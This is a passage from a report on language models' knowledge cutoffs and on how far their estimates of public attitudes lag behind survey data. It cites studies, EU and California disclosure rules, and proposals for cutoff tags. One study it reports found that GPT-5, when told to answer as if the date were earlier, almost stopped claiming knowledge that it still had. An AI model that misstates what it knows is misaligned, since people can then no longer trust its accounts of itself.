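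GPT-6 Astra, with a stated cutoff of 30 April 2026, also reached its low level in June. Li and colleagues count this as two months later than stated. One of those months comes from how they count, because a model whose knowledge ended exactly on 30 April would reach the low level in May. But the model's knowledge included some facts from after its stated cutoff, and OpenAI reports that it collected some of the training data as late as August.

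Even within finance, the dates varied by subject. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy fell to its low level in April 2026 on market movements and in August on economic policy, although August is at the limit of what the test could detect. GPT-5.6 Sol was more accurate on American questions than on Chinese ones, but its knowledge of American finance ended three months earlier than its knowledge of Chinese finance.

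Other tests show that knowledge ends before the stated date. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) repeatedly gave models a past date and asked which way the market moved next. The measured cutoff was the last month for which a model offered a recollection in more than a tenth of its attempts. Of the seven models with both a measured and an official cutoff, five had a measured cutoff three to eight months before the official one. Jia put Claude Haiku 4.5's cutoff at October 2024, while Li and colleagues put it at February 2025.

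The measured cutoff can depend even more on the type of question than on the model. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for both Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1's knowledge appeared to end that month when tested with Jia's market questions, and both models' knowledge appeared to end in September 2023 when tested with the news questions in LLMLagBench. But Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked Llama 3.3 for exact monthly figures, such as the inflation rate or a company's share price, and found that its answers were no better than guesses for months after mid-2021. Thousands of articles report a major news event, but few repeat a particular month's share price, and a model's knowledge seems to end earlier for things people write about less often.

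### What models report about their own knowledge

Asking a model for its cutoff date is unreliable. In the LLMLagBench table, Claude 3 Opus's answer was about two years off its developer's date, and GPT-OSS-120B's was nearly three years off. A model has no access to a record of its training, so it predicts an answer from the text it was trained on. When that text is collected, most writing about cutoffs concerns earlier models, which may be why several models gave September 2021, the well-known cutoff of GPT-3.5. Developers can correct the error by training a model on its own date or putting the date in its instructions, but the model then only repeats what the developer stated.

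Models are not much better at judging whether they know a particular fact. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 for 1,340 financial facts, and it chose the correct value for 76% of them, where guessing would give about 27%. In a separate round with a larger set of facts, the model could mark each answer as known or as a guess. It marked only 38% as known, but 61% of the answers it marked as guesses were correct. Llama 3.3 made the opposite error and claimed to know facts dated up to almost two years after the point where its accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

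Telling GPT-5 to answer as if the date were earlier cut its claims of knowledge from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the instruction altered how the model described its answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

### What one date can tell a user

A stated cutoff is a usable rough guide to which events a model covers. A user can expect good coverage of major events from a year or more before the date, patchy coverage for some months on either side of it, and almost none after the model's release unless it searches the web. Obscure subjects need a much wider margin.

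Neither perplexity nor questions about events can show what period a model's attitudes come from. Text written before an event can't report it, so wrong answers about events show where a model's knowledge stops. But people have written both for and against same-sex marriage for decades, while the number who hold each view has changed. A model can therefore answer a question about public support whatever its cutoff, and no sudden drop in accuracy marks the point where the answer became stale. Perplexity might show that a model best predicts the 2019 version of Wikipedia's page on same-sex marriage, but its estimate of public support could still fit a survey from 2010.

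If opinion on a social question shifted well after a model's stated cutoff date, the model has probably not learned of the shift, although later post-training data could reflect some of it. If opinion shifted before that date, the model may have absorbed all of the change or almost none, and one cannot tell which from the date.

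## Which years' attitudes models reproduce

Repeated surveys, unlike a knowledge cutoff, can show which year's attitudes a model's answers fit best. Academic researchers have run the World Values Survey since 1981, asking people around the world about their beliefs. They repeat most of the questions in each round, or wave, usually about five years apart. The seventh wave, the latest with published results, began in 2017.

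In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) combined ten of the survey's questions into a single position for each of 40 countries and tracked those positions from 1999 to 2023. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha and colleagues examined 408 questions separately and added results from a similar project, the International Social Survey Programme. Both groups found that language models often describe a country's values fairly well but understate how much those values have changed.

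### A map of values

Daryani and colleagues used a map developed by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional values to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation.

| Axis | Answers that move a country towards the second end |
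|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | God matters less; abortion is more justifiable; people are less proud of their nationality and less keen on more respect for authority; children should learn independence and determination rather than faith and obedience |
| Survival to self-expression | Homosexuality is more justifiable; people are happier, trust others more and sign petitions; free speech and a say in government matter more than order and stable prices |

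The ten questions yield 13 components, because the one about children counts four times. To put them on a common scale, the researchers subtracted the average of all respondents, $\mu_i$, from a country's average answer, $x_i$, and divided by the standard deviation, $\sigma_i$, which measures how widely individual answers vary:

$$z_i = s_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The sign $s_i$ is +1 or −1, so that higher values always mean more secular or more self-expressive. A country's position on an axis is the plain average of its components. For example, the question about homosexuality has an overall average of 3.58 on a 10-point scale and a standard deviation of 3.21. A country that averages 5.2 therefore scores about 0.5 on this component. Because the axis has five components, this adds 0.1 to the country's position. The average country lies 0.40 from the centre of the map.

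The four models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. For each question, the researchers asked what share of people would choose each answer, repeated the request ten times and averaged the results. They used three versions of the prompt, which asked about:

- "a population of adults", with no country or year
- adults living in a named country, with no year
- adults living in a named country in the year of a particular survey

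When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 from a country's latest surveyed position. Naming the country cut the distance to 0.15 for Gemini, 0.18 for Claude, 0.19 for GPT-5.5 and 0.24 for Qwen. The models therefore distinguish between countries, and by this measure the attitudes they reproduce look fairly recent.

The models' accuracy varied more by country than by model. The average error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were all among the five countries with the highest errors. A shortage of training text probably doesn't explain these high errors, since the web has plenty of writing in most of these countries' languages.

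### The survey year that an undated answer fits best

A model's answers can be close to the latest survey results but even closer to older ones. Daryani and colleagues therefore looked for each model's implicit anchor, the survey wave nearest to its answer when the prompt names a country but no year. They excluded four countries whose values had hardly changed.

| Model | Countries where the latest survey fits best | Mean lag behind the latest survey | Median lag |
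|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56% | 4.5 years | 0 years |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 58% | 4.7 years | 0 years |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 6.0 years | 5.5 years |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 7.0 years | 6.0 years |

These averages probably make the models look more outdated than they are. The lag cannot fall below zero, because there is no later survey for an answer to match. Errors can move a model's answers closer to an old survey but not to a future one, so even a model with no tendency towards the past would show a positive average lag.

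Picking a survey wave at random would match the latest one in about 11 of the 36 countries (30%) and land 1.2 waves behind on average, since 14 countries had four surveys and the rest had three. The models were 0.7 to 1.0 waves behind. Claude matched the latest survey in 13 countries, so its result is weak evidence that its attitudes come from any particular year, whether seven years back or the latest.

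Qwen matched the latest survey most often despite being the least accurate model. It may have done so because it placed countries too far towards secular and self-expression values. Most of those countries have moved in that direction, so the error tends to bring Qwen's answers closer to the latest survey.

Saha and colleagues tested undated answers question by question. They used 10,360 pairs of survey results, each pairing an older and a newer result for the same question in the same country. In France, for example, 46.5% of people agreed in 2010 that society worried too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs, but 17.4% agreed in 2020. The six models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models. For each model, they set aside the quarter of questions with the poorest fit to any survey year.

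The newest survey fitted best in only 46–48% of cases, and the oldest in 37–38%, which is also close to chance. For questions with exactly two survey years, Llama's undated prediction was closer to the newer one 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For questions with three or more, the newest year fitted best in 36% of cases, compared with 31% by chance.

### A study that found the newest survey fits best

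These results seem to conflict with *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), which found that models match the newest wave of the World Values Survey best. The researchers took 75 questions asked in the survey's fifth, sixth and seventh waves, between 2005 and 2022. They used the normalized Wasserstein distance to score how closely each model's predictions matched the survey results. For both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the average score was highest for the seventh wave.

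Two reasons may explain why models reproduce recent attitudes. The people who rate answers during post-training live in the present, so developers reward models for current views. The internet also holds far more text from recent years than from earlier ones.

Part of the conflict comes from comparing averages with results for individual countries. In Daryani and colleagues' data, the latest survey also fits best on average. Gemini's mean distance was 0.155 from the latest survey, 0.186 from the one before and 0.226 from the one before that. For Claude, the first two figures were almost equal, at 0.180 and 0.184. Because the advantage is so small, an older survey still fits better in many countries, especially as each country has two or three older surveys and only one latest survey.

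The way Liu and colleagues chose countries also favours the newest wave, the seventh. For each model, they used seventh-wave data to select only countries whose answers the model matched about as well as the worldwide average of human answers did. They then compared how well the model fitted those same countries in the fifth, sixth and seventh waves. Countries that happened to fit well in the seventh wave were more likely to be selected, which raises that wave's score. Liu and colleagues dropped three models from the comparison because each matched fewer than five countries under this rule.

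Their standard prompt also names no country. The researchers ask the model to estimate how humans in general may respond, so it gives essentially the same answer whichever country and wave they compare it with. If the fit improves from wave to wave, the countries may have moved closer to the model's general answer. This could happen even if the model's picture of any one country is years out of date.

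All three studies are consistent with a slight tendency towards recent attitudes, but this is too weak for a user to infer which period a particular answer reflects.

### Naming a year in the prompt

Daryani and colleagues tried to correct outdated answers by telling models to answer for the year of each country's latest survey. This changed the average distance between the answers and that survey by less than 0.01 in every model, which is negligible next to errors of 0.15 to 0.24. An undated question already implies the present, so a large effect was unlikely. But if an answer was outdated only because the model was unsure which year the question meant, naming the year should have made it more current.

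Saha and colleagues named both the older and the newer year of each pair, and compared the errors with those of the undated prediction.

| Effect of naming a year | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| Prediction came closer to that year's survey | 20–44% of cases |
| Prediction moved further away | 25–44% of cases |
| Prediction stayed exactly the same | 11–54% of cases |

The gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Where attitudes had been stable or changed only moderately, naming either year made predictions slightly worse on average in all six models.

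The exception was the older year of a pair in which attitudes had shifted very strongly, by at least 0.20 on the 0-to-1 scale. Naming that year reduced the average error by 0.03 to 0.05 in every model, while naming the newer year of the same pairs changed it by at most 0.005. Naming a year in the prompt can therefore move an answer partway towards the attitudes of a very different past, but it does almost nothing for a user who wants to know what people think now.

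### How much of the change models reproduce

If a model's picture of a country were only out of date, it might still describe earlier years correctly. Both groups tested this by asking about several years and measuring how much the answers changed.

Daryani and colleagues drew an arrow on the map from each country's first surveyed position to its last, and another between the positions given by each model's answers for the same two years. The arrows pointed in broadly the same direction, less than 90 degrees apart, for 83–92% of the 36 countries. But the models' arrows were too short. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, including Germany, Brazil, Turkey and Thailand, the median arrow covered 45% of the real distance for Claude, 56% for Gemini, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 68% for Qwen.

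Meanwhile, the models exaggerated the movement in Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus, the four countries that had hardly changed. The surveys recorded a median movement of 0.097, while the models' answers moved by 0.113 to 0.170. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, but both errors would follow if a model applied a mild version of the worldwide trend to every country.

To test this possibility, the researchers split each path into steps from one survey to the next and measured the agreement between a model's step and the real one with the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when both steps point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The researchers then shuffled the order of the model's steps, so that its change for 2005–2012 might be compared with the country's change in 2012–2017. If a model only applies a general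 trend, shuffling should have little effect on the agreement.

| Model | Average cosine, right periods | Average cosine, shuffled periods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Most of the agreement remained after the shuffling. Only Gemini's drop held up in every version of the test, including one that excluded countries with missing questions. Qwen's answers reproduced more of the real change than any other model's, but the timing of its changes was unrelated to the timing of the real ones.

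Saha and colleagues found the same pattern in individual questions. They counted a prediction as accurate if it came within 0.10 of that year's survey result. The table compares questions on which attitudes were stable with those on which they shifted very strongly. The last column covers only cases where a model gave different answers for the two years.

| Model | Both years accurate, stable attitudes | Both years accurate, very strong shift | Median share of a very strong shift reproduced |
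|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.3% | 19.5% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 68.3% | 18.5% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 13.7% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.1% | 11.5% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.5% | 9.7% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 54.3% | 10.4% | 30% |

Even when attitudes had shifted very strongly, the models gave identical predictions for both years in 10–33% of cases. When the predictions differed, they usually moved in the right direction. For stable attitudes, the models predicted a noticeable change in 30–36% of cases.

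Llama underestimated the change in the importance of religion in the United States, wrongly predicted no change in Australia, overestimated the change in South Korea and predicted a change in the wrong direction in India.

The researchers also tested each model's undated prediction against both years' surveys. Most attitudes were stable or shifted moderately, by less than 0.10, and on these questions the undated prediction was accurate for both years more often than the predictions made for each year. For shifts between 0.10 and 0.20, it was accurate for both years in 16–25% of cases, compared with 23–37% for the dated predictions. For very strong shifts, those above 0.20, a single prediction can't be accurate for both years because it can't be within 0.10 of both surveys.

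### Countries that changed direction

A general trend is most misleading when a country's values reverse direction. Daryani and colleagues identified six countries whose values had clearly reversed between surveys: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. They measured each change of direction as an angle, where 0 degrees means continuing in the same direction and 180 degrees means reversing completely. The actual angles ranged from 129 to 169 degrees.

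A reversal counted as reproduced if the model turned by at least 120 degrees at the same survey and its two steps around the turn covered at least half the real distance. Of the 24 cases (four models in each of six countries), four met both conditions: Claude and GPT-5.5 for Japan, GPT-5.5 for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan.

In three more cases, the answers turned sharply enough but moved too little. Claude's answers for Zimbabwe turned by 150 degrees, close to the real 146, but covered only 19% of the distance. Qwen's answers never turned sharply for any of the six countries.

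Chance alone could account for the seven sharp turns. If each model's steps had pointed in random directions, about a third of the cases, or eight, would have turned by at least 120 degrees. The sample is small, and Indonesia and Zimbabwe each had only three surveys, so only one possible turning point. Still, these results give no reason to rely on a model to report that a social trend has reversed.

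### Subjects and regions with the largest errors

Saha and colleagues also compared subjects and regions, grouping together all shifts of 0.10 or more. The gap in accuracy between stable attitudes and these larger shifts was widest for democracy and political engagement. When attitudes on these questions were stable, the models predicted both years accurately in 71% of cases, the second-best result for any subject in the World Values Survey. For the larger shifts, the figure fell to 17%, the worst result.

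The models did better on questions about family life in the International Social Survey Programme. They were accurate for both years in 40% of cases with larger shifts, even though attitudes to the family had shifted further than those on any other subject in that survey. Their predictions changed in the right direction 94% of the time. On democracy, social inequality and work, predictions changed in the right direction in only 45–52% of cases, and often did not change at all.

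One plausible reason is that views on family life have moved in the same direction in many countries for decades, so the general trend predicts them well. Support for democracy or army rule can rise or fall with a coup, a scandal or an economic crisis. Whatever the cause, a model's accuracy on a subject while opinion is stable is a poor predictor of its accuracy after opinion shifts.

The regional results are similar. When attitudes were stable, the models were about equally accurate for Western countries (71%), the Middle East and North Africa (72%) and sub-Saharan Africa (73%). The table gives the results for larger attitude shifts in the World Values Survey.

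| Region | Both years accurate, larger shifts |
|---|---|
| Western countries | 35% |
| Latin America | 29% |
| Eastern Europe and Central Asia | 28% |
| East Asia | 21% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 19% |
| South and Southeast Asia | 16% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 16% |

Attitudes had shifted somewhat further in the Middle East and North Africa than in Western countries, which may explain part of that gap. Shifts in South and Southeast Asia were closer to those in Western countries, but the models did just as badly there. Giving every country equal weight hardly changed the results, so a few countries with many questions do not account for them.

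Regions differ much less in the International Social Survey Programme, where the figure is 30% for Western countries and 23–29% for the other regions with enough data. The two surveys cover different questions and countries, so the size of the regional gap is uncertain.

### The age of the surveys and the limits of prompting

These studies measure how far models lag behind the latest survey, which is itself years old. For the United States, Russia and Argentina, the latest results in the study by Daryani and colleagues date from 2017, and most other countries' results date from 2018 to 2020. A model with no measured lag for the United States therefore matches the attitudes of 2017 better than those of earlier surveys. The method cannot show whether that model also reflects American attitudes in 2026 or has missed every change since 2017. *ChronoCulture* contains no data from after 2022, because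 the eighth wave of the World Values Survey had not come out when Saha and colleagues wrote.

The age of the surveys also rules out missing recent text as the main cause of the models' errors. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have stated knowledge cutoffs in late 2023, after the last survey in *ChronoCulture*, so the changes they failed to reproduce happened before their training text ended. In many cases, researchers had already published the figures. As with the effective cutoffs for Wikipedia, a model can be trained on newer material and still give answers that fit older material.

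The map lacks data on some questions where attitudes may be changing most. For nine countries, the researchers had to leave out at least one component because a survey had too few answers to it. These include the questions on homosexuality in Egypt, Iraq, Morocco, Peru and Turkey, and on abortion in three of those countries. National averages can also hide opposite changes in attitudes, for example among young and old people.

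Both groups asked models to report what a population thinks, not to give their own views on abortion or army rule, which post-training may have shaped more directly. A model could underestimate how far a country's attitudes have shifted and still give the newer view as its own.

Finally, Daryani and colleagues caution that a model's parameters may contain information about the past that a survey question with a date in it does not retrieve. Saha and colleagues told their models to return only percentages, so the models could not work through what had happened in a country between two dates. When they reworded the instructions for Llama on a sample of 300 pairs, its predictions changed by 0.06 to 0.07 on average, about as much as many real attitudes change in a decade. Under each wording, accuracy still fell as attitudes shifted further, and the model still underestimated the larger changes.

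## Attaching the cutoff date to a model's outputs

Naming a year in the prompt does little to make a model's answer more current, but attaching the cutoff date to the answer could still help the reader. Arbel proposes a cutoff tag for this purpose but does not describe what it would look like.

### A sample tag

A single date would leave out much of what affects how current a social judgment is. The fuller sample below accompanies an invented result in which 58% of 200 simulated respondents said it was rude to phone someone without texting first. The query and the survey check are also invented, but the model and its other dates are real.

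| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | gpt-6-astra |
| Method | 200 sessions with personas of American adults; no standing instructions; web search off |
| Stated knowledge cutoff | 30 April 2026 |
| Latest training data | August 2026 |
| Measured effective cutoff | June 2026 for finance; none for attitudes |
| Post-training date | No separate date from the developer |
| Date of the query | 1 December 2026 |
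| Last check against a survey | October 2026, on a related question: the model was 9 points above a survey of 500 American adults |

The software that runs the sessions can fill in the model version, the method and the query date. Someone has to look up the developer's dates, and a researcher has to measure the effective cutoff. The last entry requires a survey. Most readers would need only a short version, such as "GPT-6 Astra, text to April 2026, attitudes last checked October 2026", with a link to the full record.

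The tag should include the method because two answers from the same model can differ for reasons unrelated to its cutoff. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 1,350 pairs of requests about 150 political topics, with each pair made up of the same request from opposite political perspectives. With no added instructions, the model acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time. On claude.ai, where Anthropic gives the model standing instructions to engage even-handedly, the figure was 60.2%. The cutoff was the same in both settings, although the test measured how the model discusses politics rather than how well it estimates opinion.

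The version name in a tag also needs care. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists only one snapshot (a fixed version that customers can lock in), and it has the same name as the model. If OpenAI adds other snapshots, a tag will have to name the one that produced the answer.

### Training summaries under EU law

The closest thing to a legally required cutoff tag is a form that applies to whole models. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models, including free and open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to give the month in which they last collected training data and say whether they continue to train the model on new data after that date.

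The company publishes the summary on its website and includes it wherever it distributes the model. The template does not require a date on individual answers. The summaries are mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, although the Commission also expects researchers to use them to study a model's limitations.

The form covers every stage of training, including post-training, but it reveals little about the age of the attitudes in the data. Companies give the amount of text only in very broad ranges and do not have to disclose the mix of sources, so a reader cannot tell whether text from the latest year makes up a tenth of the data or a thousandth. Companies must describe the examples that people wrote for post-training, but do not have to date them.

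The rules for modified models can make a model look newer than it is. Suppose a company takes a model trained on text up to 2024 and changes it so much that the law treats the company as the modified model's provider. The company's summary covers only the data it added, perhaps from 2026, and refers readers to the original model for the rest. Anyone who uses the latest date in that summary as the tag will write 2026, although much of what the model learned came from text from 2024 or earlier.

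The opposite error occurs when the published date is older than the newest training data. This can happen between updates, because a developer that continues to train a model already on the market must update its summary only every six months, or sooner if the new data changes the summary materially.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly and request corrections. Fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they put on the market before August 2025.

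Companies still have a lot of leeway in how they complete the template, even though enforcement has begun. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) accompanied the model's EU release on 3 September. Where the template requires the latest date of data collection, OpenAI writes that it collected some of the data "no later than 6 August 2026". Taken literally, this does not rule out later data, though OpenAI probably means that collection ended that day. It used the same wording for GPT-5.2, with August 2025 as the date. OpenAI does not state in the GPT-6 Astra entry whether training continues, and it adds that what it discloses about the types and quantities of data also applies to all later releases of the model.

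OpenAI also reports that the web crawling for GPT-6 Astra ran from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so someone else may have made the earliest crawls. Because the knowledge cutoff is 30 April, a tag for this model could accurately give a date in April, May or August, depending on what the date describes.

### California's disclosure law and developers' own pages

California has a similar law, often known by its bill number, AB 2013. Under California's *Civil Code section 3111*, developers have had to post information about their training data since 1 January 2026. This includes the period in which they collected the data, whether collection continues, and when they first used the data. The duty arises again with each substantial modification. Retraining or fine-tuning counts if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, according to Popular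 AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

To comply, OpenAI published one short page for all its systems, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. The company states there that it started collecting data in about 2018, is still collecting it, and first used its datasets in 2021. The page gives no cutoff for any model. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to base their disclosures on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so statements this general may become common.

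The courts may still strike the law down. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025. It argues that the law compels speech, exposes trade secrets and is too vague, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown it was likely to win, Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports, so developers must still comply.

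xAI's objection is that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what data to collect. A bare cutoff date reveals far less, and several large developers publish one voluntarily. They do not always make it easy to interpret, however. Anthropic now shows a single date, June 2026, for each of the four models in its main comparison. It refers readers to its Transparency Hub for the separate reliable-knowledge and training-data cutoffs, but the hub's summary tables for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 give only a release month.

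A developer can also put the cutoff date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The reader then sees the date only if the model mentions it, and researchers who use the model without those instructions never see it.

Content-provenance standards such as C2PA offer another way to deliver a tag. C2PA lets software attach a signed record of a file's origin and editing history. If the record names the exact model version, a reader can look up the cutoff. But a lawyer who copies two sentences from a chat window into a court filing will usually copy the text without its metadata. For short pieces of text, the tag would have to be part of what people copy.

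### From a date to a better judgment

Arbel's case for tagging is that users can adjust for what has changed. For that to work, five things must be true:

1. The date is right.
2. The judgment reflects attitudes at that date.
3. The user sees the date.
4. The user knows how attitudes have changed since then.
5. The user corrects the answer by the right amount.

If each of these five held independently in 80% of cases, all five would hold in about a third of cases. In practice, some are much more doubtful than others.

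An inaccurate date is the easiest problem to fix. In tests on news events, a model's knowledge often ends within a few months of the stated cutoff, though the gap can be years for particular texts such as Wikipedia pages. Including the type of date and the subject it applies to in the tag can fix much of this problem.

The judgment is much less likely to reflect attitudes at the cutoff date. The surveys predated the models' cutoffs, so the newest was the closest to them, but it fitted the models' undated answers best only slightly more often than chance would predict.

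Users also have to see the date. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra's cutoff among technical details such as the maximum length of an answer, on a page that someone using the model through a legal research product has no reason to visit. Even Arbel's article reports one answer without giving the model's cutoff or the date of the query. To illustrate how a regulator might study "made in the USA" labels, Arbel asked GPT-4.5 about a bicycle assembled in California with a Chinese frame and American wheels and gears. According to his footnote, which mentions a screenshot, the model answered that the label would be misleading.

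Printing the cutoff date beside every answer would not help users see which answers are likely to become outdated. The same label would appear next to the height of a mountain and next to a judgment about sexual harassment, though only the judgment is likely to change. Existing warnings may even mislead users. Anthropic's public help page warns that its models may not know about events or information from after their cutoffs. From this, a reader could easily conclude that a model's idea of what is rude or unfair does not become outdated.

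An experiment on cutoff tags would need to measure whether people move their estimates in the right direction, not only whether they notice the tags or trust the answer less. A general warning that AI makes mistakes works if people check the answer, but a cutoff tag, as Arbel intends it, works only if people correct their estimates in the right direction.

To do that, they need to know how attitudes have changed, and a date alone is little help. The Federal Trade Commission knew how old its survey on "made in the USA" labels was, but it lacked a current measure of how people understood the label, and Arbel writes that the agency's budget limited its ability to get one. Someone given a language model's answer with a cutoff date attached has the same problem, and also cannot assume that the answer was right as of that date.

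The tag is most useful when someone has no current survey on the question itself but has recent evidence on a similar one. For example, a regulator might know from repeated polls that people have become less tolerant of hidden fees in general, and apply that trend to a simulated result about a particular fee.

### Correcting by the right amount

Even a perfectly informed user can end up with the wrong figure. Let $s(t)$ be the share of people who hold a view in year $t$, $c$ the year on the tag, $n$ the present year and $m$ the model's answer. A user who knows exactly how far opinion has moved since the cutoff will correct the answer to

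$$m + s(n) - s(c)$$

The true figure is $s(n)$, so the remaining error is $m - s(c)$. The correction removes the error caused by change since the cutoff but keeps any error the answer already had about the cutoff year.

Suppose 50% of people found a certain remark offensive in 2015, 62% in 2026 and 64% in 2028. In 2028, a user consults a model with a 2026 cutoff tag and adds 2 points to its answer to account for the change since then. The result is correct if the model reproduces 2026 attitudes, but 12 points too low if it reproduces those of 2015.

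| Year the model's answer fits | Model's answer | After adding 2 points | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 50% | 52% | 12 points too low |
| 2026 | 62% | 64% | None |
| 2028, because of recent post-training | 64% | 66% | 2 points too high |

The user makes the same correction each time, and it is exactly right if the model's attitudes match the date on the tag. If the model instead reproduces the attitudes of 2015, most of the error remains. If post-training has already brought the model up to date, the correction introduces an error.

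Users who have to guess the size of the correction may also make it too small. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which people adjusted a random number to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who started from 10 and 45% among those who started from 65. The experiment didn't involve AI or dates, but a model's answer seems more relevant than a random number, so people have more reason to stay close to it.

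Someone who does not know which way opinion has moved can instead give an old answer less weight. Arbel recommends treating model outputs as Bayesian priors, which are starting estimates that people revise as evidence comes in. He imagines a judge whose model estimates that 68% of teenagers would take the Pepsi commercial as an offer. Suppose a survey of 100 teenagers then finds 50%. If the judge counts the model's answer as equivalent to 20 survey responses, the combined estimate is

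$$\frac{20 \times 68\% + 100 \times 50\%}{120} = 53\%$$

If the model is old and the judge counts its answer as only 5 responses, the estimate falls to 51%. The judge does not have to guess the direction of the change. However, the cutoff date does not determine whether the answer should count as 20 responses, 5 or none. Arbel's imagined judge applies a "significant discounting" to the 68% figure but does not put a number on it. The judge discounts the figure because it fits poorly with contract law, not because of the model's age.

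### Grounds for an objection

Attaching a cutoff date to an answer can be useful even if the answer is not corrected, because the date can show that the answer does not account for a later event. A reader who saw "September 2021" beside GPT-3.5's estimate of American opinion on the 2022 invasion of Ukraine would have had good reason to disregard the estimate. A cutoff date after the invasion would not have shown that the estimate was right.

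This reasoning also helps with questions about the past. If all of a model's training data dates from 2015 or earlier, the model cannot have absorbed the attitudes of 2020. That matters to a court judging conduct in 2015. In both cases, the tag must also record any web search and later post-training, since either could bring in newer material.

In a lawsuit, the opposing party has the strongest incentive to look for such gaps. Arbel wants courts that rely on simulated respondents to disclose the model, the prompt and the personas, so that the parties can respond with other models or prompts. He suggests the federal rule on court-appointed expert witnesses as a possible framework. If courts also disclosed the cutoff and query date, an opponent could point to an event the model missed or repeat the question with a newer model. If the two models disagree, the result depends on the choice of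 model. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may be outdated in the same way.

An opponent can repeat the original test only while the model is available. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives the model's earliest retirement date as 9 June 2027, a year after its release. By then, its newest training data will be about 17 months old. If a case is still running after the model is retired, the cutoff tag and the saved answers may be the only evidence of how someone produced the result.

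These benefits take little work to obtain, since software can record the version and query date automatically and developers already publish most of the other dates. The bigger drawback is that a date can falsely reassure readers. "August 2026" beside a percentage looks like the date of an opinion poll, even if the attitudes behind the figure are ten years older. A company selling simulated respondents also has an incentive to choose the latest date it can defend. Arbel worries that companies marketing "AI jury prediction" may play down the method's limitations.

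Attaching the cutoff date also shifts responsibility for outdated results to the user. In one of Arbel's examples, a tenant disputes a repair bill and tests the landlord's position on a panel of simulated respondents. If the result is out of date, the company that sold the panel can reply that it disclosed the cutoff. The tenant probably has no recent survey to correct the result, while a large landlord could afford to commission one.

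Accurately recording the last survey check in the tag would reduce both drawbacks. If nobody has compared the model's answers on the subject with a recent survey, the tag should show "attitudes not checked" as prominently as the date. Replacing those words with a result is expensive. Arbel cites a 2004 estimate that a survey costs the US federal government $65,000, and federal agencies need approval, with a 60-day public comment period, before they question ten or more people. But a single survey could support many tags, because the comparison would apply to every answer the same model version gives on that question.

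## Keeping models out of areas where attitudes change quickly

Whereas a cutoff tag leaves the user to correct an outdated answer, a domain restriction keeps the question from reaching the model. Someone then has to decide which questions to restrict. Arbel advises avoiding rapidly changing subjects but doesn't say how rapid the change must be, so two lawyers could both follow the advice and still disagree about whether to use a model to estimate opinion on same-sex marriage.

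### A rule with a tolerance

The advice needs a number. Let $r$ be the distance that opinion on a question moves in a typical year, $y$ the number of years between the model's effective cutoff for that question and the date that matters, and $T$ the largest change the user can accept. The rule is to keep the model away from the question when

$$r \times y > T$$

A reasonable starting tolerance is 0.10, or 10 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, which is the margin Saha and colleagues use to count a prediction as accurate. A court would want a smaller tolerance if a few points could decide the case, and a company trying out slogans could accept a larger one.

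Opinion on army rule in Bangladesh moved by 0.25 over 22 years, or about 0.011 a year. At that pace, opinion takes about nine years to move by as much as the tolerance. If a model's answers match the attitudes of three years ago, the lag accounts for an error of about 0.03, so the rule allows the model's use.

The model's effective cutoff is the hardest number to supply. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, but Daryani and colleagues found that models lagged the latest survey by an average of 4.5 to 7.0 years, depending on the model. The table applies the rule in December 2026 to a model with a stated cutoff of April 2026. It uses American support for same-sex marriage as the example, which changed by about 0.017 a year between 1996 and 2022.

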